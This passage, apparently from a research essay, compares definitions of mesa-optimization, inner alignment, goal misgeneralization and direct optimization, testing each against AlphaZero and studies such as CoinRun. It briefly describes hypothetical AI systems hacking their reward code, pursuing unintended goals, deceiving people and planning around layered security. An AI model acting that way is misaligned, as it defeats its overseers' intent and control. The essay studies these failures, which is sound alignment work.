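In the row on objectives, programmers write the planner but not its goal. Byrnes says this is because a system that learns about the world from scratch has no concept of, say, a paperclip in its source code, so programmers have nothing to attach the goal to. AlphaZero's programmers did not have this problem because the rules of chess define a win.

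The last two rows concern practice. A steered optimizer might learn over one long run, which its programmers would stop and debug if it went wrong. Byrnes knew of no existing examples three years after AlphaZero appeared, so he probably didn't mean the concept to include AlphaZero, which has a hand-coded planner and learns from game results but doesn't form its own goals. The concept also does depend on where the search came from, since it requires programmers to have written the search, while the 2019 definition requires training to have produced it.

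Byrnes's more recent *The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026, defines a brain-like AI as inner-aligned if its learned value function rates plans in line with the reward they would eventually bring. Byrnes warns that the term "inner alignment" comes from the 2019 paper, where it described a different arrangement.

This definition is easy to apply to AlphaZero, whose value head predicts the game's result. In the earlier example of a forced loss, the value head gave 0.4 to positions that led to a result of −1, so AlphaZero would be inner-misaligned by 1.4 in those positions. We would not have to decide first whether the value head is an objective or an estimate, which was the difficulty with Shah's objection.

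The definition therefore covers hand-written planners with bad learned values, for which the 2019 paper had no separate name. But it also applies the same term to an ordinary misjudged chess position and to a robot that pursues the wrong goal. It also doesn't help predict when training will produce a search.

Agreement between value and reward is sometimes undesirable. Byrnes points out that a perfectly accurate value function would rate a plan to hack the reward code highly, because the plan would bring a lot of reward. Learning to rate it highly would improve inner alignment but make the system worse. AlphaZero cannot consider such a plan because its tree contains only legal moves.

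Byrnes also uses MuZero to show how much a hand-coded planner depends on its reward. According to *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, MuZero would produce random outputs forever if the reward were always 0. Its tree search would still run, but there would be no reward for it to find.

### Goals inferred from behavior

A definition can also depend only on how a trained system behaves in new situations, whatever its internal algorithm. *Goal misgeneralization*, for example, occurs when the system stays competent in those situations but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

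Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition. Let τ be a sequence of states and actions in the new environment. They compute p_agt(τ), the probability of τ averaged over agents with many possible goals, and p_dev(τ), its probability averaged over "devices" that follow fixed policies without optimizing anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

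p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, they applied this test to a policy that walked to where the goal had been during training. The test gave a 99.99% probability that the policy was an agent. It gave only 6.7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible as the environment grows.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, often skipping the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

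The agent's critic and policy had learned different wrong goals. The critic, a value function that helps train the policy, gave the highest values to positions next to the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the policy ran through it in all 114 trials that reached it. The critic does not affect the agent's moves after training, whereas AlphaZero's value head does affect play.

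Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a definition that applies beyond reinforcement learning. In a test setting, it requires that

1. the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform well;
2. its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal;
3. its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

The model need not represent a goal internally. For example, Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3", each with exactly two unknowns. The model learned to request the unknown values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded, "What's 6?" This behavior fits the goal of asking at least one question first but does not suggest a search.

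Whether AlphaZero meets this definition's conditions can vary with the setting. KataGo's lost rings are the best candidate for a case that meets all three. They meet the second condition, but it's unclear whether they meet the first, since retraining stopped particular attacks without removing the general weakness. The third is even harder to establish. KataGo was good at reaching positions that its own value head rated highly, but so is almost any program that maximizes its own evaluation. Shah and colleagues wanted their examples to involve a non-trivial task, and nobody has identified one that KataGo was performing well while it lost.

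A different hand-written planner could easily qualify. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward model. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model can increase goal misgeneralization, because the system then plans more competently toward the wrong goal. This argument applies whether the planning procedure was learned or written by hand.

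Goal misgeneralization covers most of Shah's worry about learned objectives, and researchers can test for it without examining the network's internals. However, Shah and colleagues concede that the concept does not predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one. Many of their examples were also designed to produce failures, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

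### Keys, chests and people

Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that the 2019 definition leaves out clear cases of inner alignment failure. In Barnett's example, an agent in a maze with keys and chests earns a reward for opening chests. If keys are scarce in training, "go to the nearest key" is a good way to earn reward. A simple network could follow this rule by moving along a wall until it sees a key. In a maze full of keys, it would keep collecting useless ones, but it would never compare routes or plans. Its only selection would be the final step of picking the action with the highest output.

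Langosco and colleagues later built this environment. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. This failure is clear whether or not the agent searched internally, which the researchers did not investigate.

Barnett also thought that the definition excludes humans, although people often cite humans as an example of mesa-optimizers produced by evolution. Most human action is habit, and nobody has found an explicit objective function in the brain. A commenter replied that the September 11 attackers must have searched through plans. Barnett accepted that such planning might count, but was thinking of ordinary activities like walking or talking.

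Another commenter imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Bob for one hour a day, and Carol never, though she would walk through an open door. Five layers of security that each work 90% of the time would hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, but Bob would look for a plan that defeats all five at once. That makes him nearly as dangerous as Alice, even though he lives much like Carol. The example is a good reply to the point about humans, because it shows that a small amount of explicit search can make a system dangerous. It does not help with the key collector, which may do no explicit search.

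Barnett preferred the term *malign generalization*, which describes a system that is trained to do one thing but does another in deployment, with results worse than complete failure. When a commenter asked for a realistic case without mesa-optimization, Barnett did not have a detailed one ready. Shah and colleagues later described an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and scored far worse than random movement would have. The agent's behavior fits Barnett's term on a small scale, although the experiment does not rule out an internal search.

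AlphaZero cannot generalize malignly at a board game, because a program that fails completely just loses the game, and no result is worse than that. The term "malign generalization" is useful for deciding which failures matter most, but its definition doesn't cover what causes them.

Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, agreed with Barnett that mesa-optimization is too specific a concept for the practical worry. But he thought "malign generalisation" alone would be too vague, and expected solutions to come from a definite view of how agents work. He wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals can differ from the criterion used to select it, whether or not the system is an optimizer. The two differ by design in AlphaZero, where gradient descent selects weights that make accurate predictions and the program uses them to search for winning moves.

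In the same discussion, Shah distinguished three levels of generality. The broadest covers any harmful generalization, the middle one covers systems that behave as if they had the wrong goal, and the narrowest requires an explicit search, world model and utility function. Shah feared that readers of the 2019 paper would worry only about the narrowest. AlphaZero is an unusually clear example of the structure that the paper described, with the tree search as its search, the rules as its world model and the final score as its utility function. Programmers wrote all three, however, so it is a poor example of the danger.

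### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* keeps the requirement of search and drops the question of origin. A *direct* optimizer works out a good answer when it meets a problem. In a position s, it computes

a\* = argmax over a of U(s, a)

where U is some measure of how good action a is. An *amortized* optimizer learns from many solved problems. Training finds the weights

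θ\* = argmin over θ of Σ ℓ(f_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where aᵢ is a good answer to problem sᵢ and ℓ measures the error. For a new problem, the system simply returns f_θ\*(s).

"Amortized" means that computation done up front is spread over many later uses. Suppose a search needs 800 network evaluations per position and a trained policy needs one. Searching 1,000 positions to create training data takes 800,000 evaluations. Each later answer from the policy saves 799, so the savings match the evaluations used to create the data after about 1,000 more positions, not counting the training itself.

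Millidge uses Monte Carlo tree search as the standard example of direct optimization and describes AlphaGo as a hybrid with direct optimization at its core. AlphaZero is the same kind of hybrid, with a policy head that is an amortized version of its search.

The distinction matters for safety because the two kinds of optimizer respond differently to more computing power. A direct optimizer can use it to search deeper and find a plan unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer depends on how well its network generalizes from past solutions, so Millidge expects its behavior to stay closer to its training data. The 2019 term "mesa-optimization" does not capture this difference between AlphaZero with its search and AlphaZero without it.

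Millidge's definition of a direct optimizer closely restates the 2019 paper's definition of an *optimizer*. A forum reader objected that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer, but this is only half right, because a mesa-optimizer must also be learned, and AlphaZero's tree search was hand-coded.

Millidge can restate the 2019 paper's question as whether amortized training will create a direct optimizer inside the network, but this requires bringing back the distinction between what training produced and what programmers wrote. Millidge was unsure of the answer but thought that powerful direct optimizers would be hard to fit into most current networks, which have a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat steps as a tree search does. A language model might get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

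### Search as a matter of degree

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* questions whether a learned search would look like Millidge's direct optimization. The essay compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster can do hardly any searching in that time and relies instead on habits shaped by years of slower searching. The resulting move approximates what a proper search would find.

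The argument is partly that tree search would use a network's space inefficiently, since a network with n layers could carry out only about n steps of the search and would have to store a similar procedure in each layer. Heuristics that skip several steps at once would probably play better. The essay therefore predicts that a network trained on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit, would not rediscover the textbook algorithms. It also predicts that a language model would use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though the same tree search algorithm can play both games.

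The evidence from inside chess networks fits this picture fairly well. In Lc0's network, for example, look-ahead is only one influence on the move. The Sokoban agents are more search-like, but their networks run repeatedly, and by the essay's own account its arguments would need rethinking for such networks.

If the essay is right, training produces mesa-optimization in degrees, and there is no point at which it first appears. The essay suggests paying most attention to the kind that could support long-term plans with catastrophic results. By that standard, a weak internal planner that can reason about people matters more than a strong one that can only play chess.

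The essay does not expect networks to learn a procedure as clean as AlphaZero's tree search. AlphaZero's network might do some mesa-optimization in the weaker sense, though not the dangerous kind. This approach fits what researchers have found in real networks, but counting learned searches would require an agreed threshold, which the essay does not give.

### The verdicts compared

| Definition | Is the search's origin relevant? | Is search required? | Verdict on AlphaZero |
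|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimizer (2019) | Yes, training must produce it | Yes | Tree search does not count; network uncertain |
| Steered optimizer | Yes, programmers must write it | Yes | Similar, but its final goal is coded |
| Byrnes's inner alignment | No | It must evaluate plans | Misaligned where the value head is wrong |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | No | Depends on the setting; no clear case |
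| Malign generalization | No | No | Impossible in a board game |
| Direct optimizer | No | Yes | Yes, through its tree search |
| Mesa-optimization by degree | Yes, it concerns what networks learn | Only search-like steps | Tree search does not count; network perhaps a little |

Of the definitions that do not require the search to be learned, only Millidge's definition of "direct optimizer" clearly includes AlphaZero because of its tree search, and that term does not name a danger. The broader definitions of the danger do not straightforwardly include AlphaZero. These definitions therefore give little support for calling AlphaZero a mesa-optimizer.

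### Recent usage and the case for looking inside

Researchers disagree about how mesa-optimization relates to goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues call it a type of goal misgeneralization, but under the 2019 definition a mesa-optimizer can have the intended objective, so this cannot be quite right. Langosco and colleagues treat them as distinct phenomena that can occur together or separately. They add that a mesa-optimizer might pursue the right objective by unwanted means, or deceive people even in situations like those in training.

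Some recent papers discuss the danger without using the term "mesa-optimization". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "goal misgeneralization" for an AI that learns a goal that seems correct in training but later turns out to be wrong. The AI does not have to use search to fit this definition. Byrnes's 2026 text also uses the term, as another name for a failure of inner alignment.

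*The Veto Variable* (2026) reserves "mesa-optimization" for a learned optimizer whose objective diverges from the training objective, and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization. This is narrower than the 2019 definition, which also includes learned optimizers whose objective matches the training objective. The name "MesaNet" applies the prefix to a layer with a hand-designed optimizer. These are only a few papers, but none of them calls a system a "mesa-optimizer" merely because programmers gave it a search algorithm.

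On AXRP, Hubinger argued that when two models behave identically, only inductive bias, and so internal structure, can explain which one training produces. Filan challenged this, suggesting that behavior might be easier to predict, since gradient descent mostly selects for behavior and researchers understand little about what happens inside networks. Hubinger agreed that training focuses on behavior but considered this a problem in itself, and wanted ways to train networks for internal properties too.

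CoinRun supports part of this defense. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in training, so the reward cannot explain why the agent learned to go right. But the agent may have learned this only because the direction was easier to learn than the coin, which has nothing to do with search. Hubinger's argument is therefore a good reason to study the internals of networks, but it is a reason to define search only for people who want to know when networks learn to search.

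That question still matters because a key collector that follows walls and one that plans routes may fail in the same way in one maze and very differently in a larger one. A behavioral definition puts both in the same category until someone finds a test that separates them. Millidge's definition separates them at once, but it also puts the route planner, whose search is learned, in the same category as AlphaZero.
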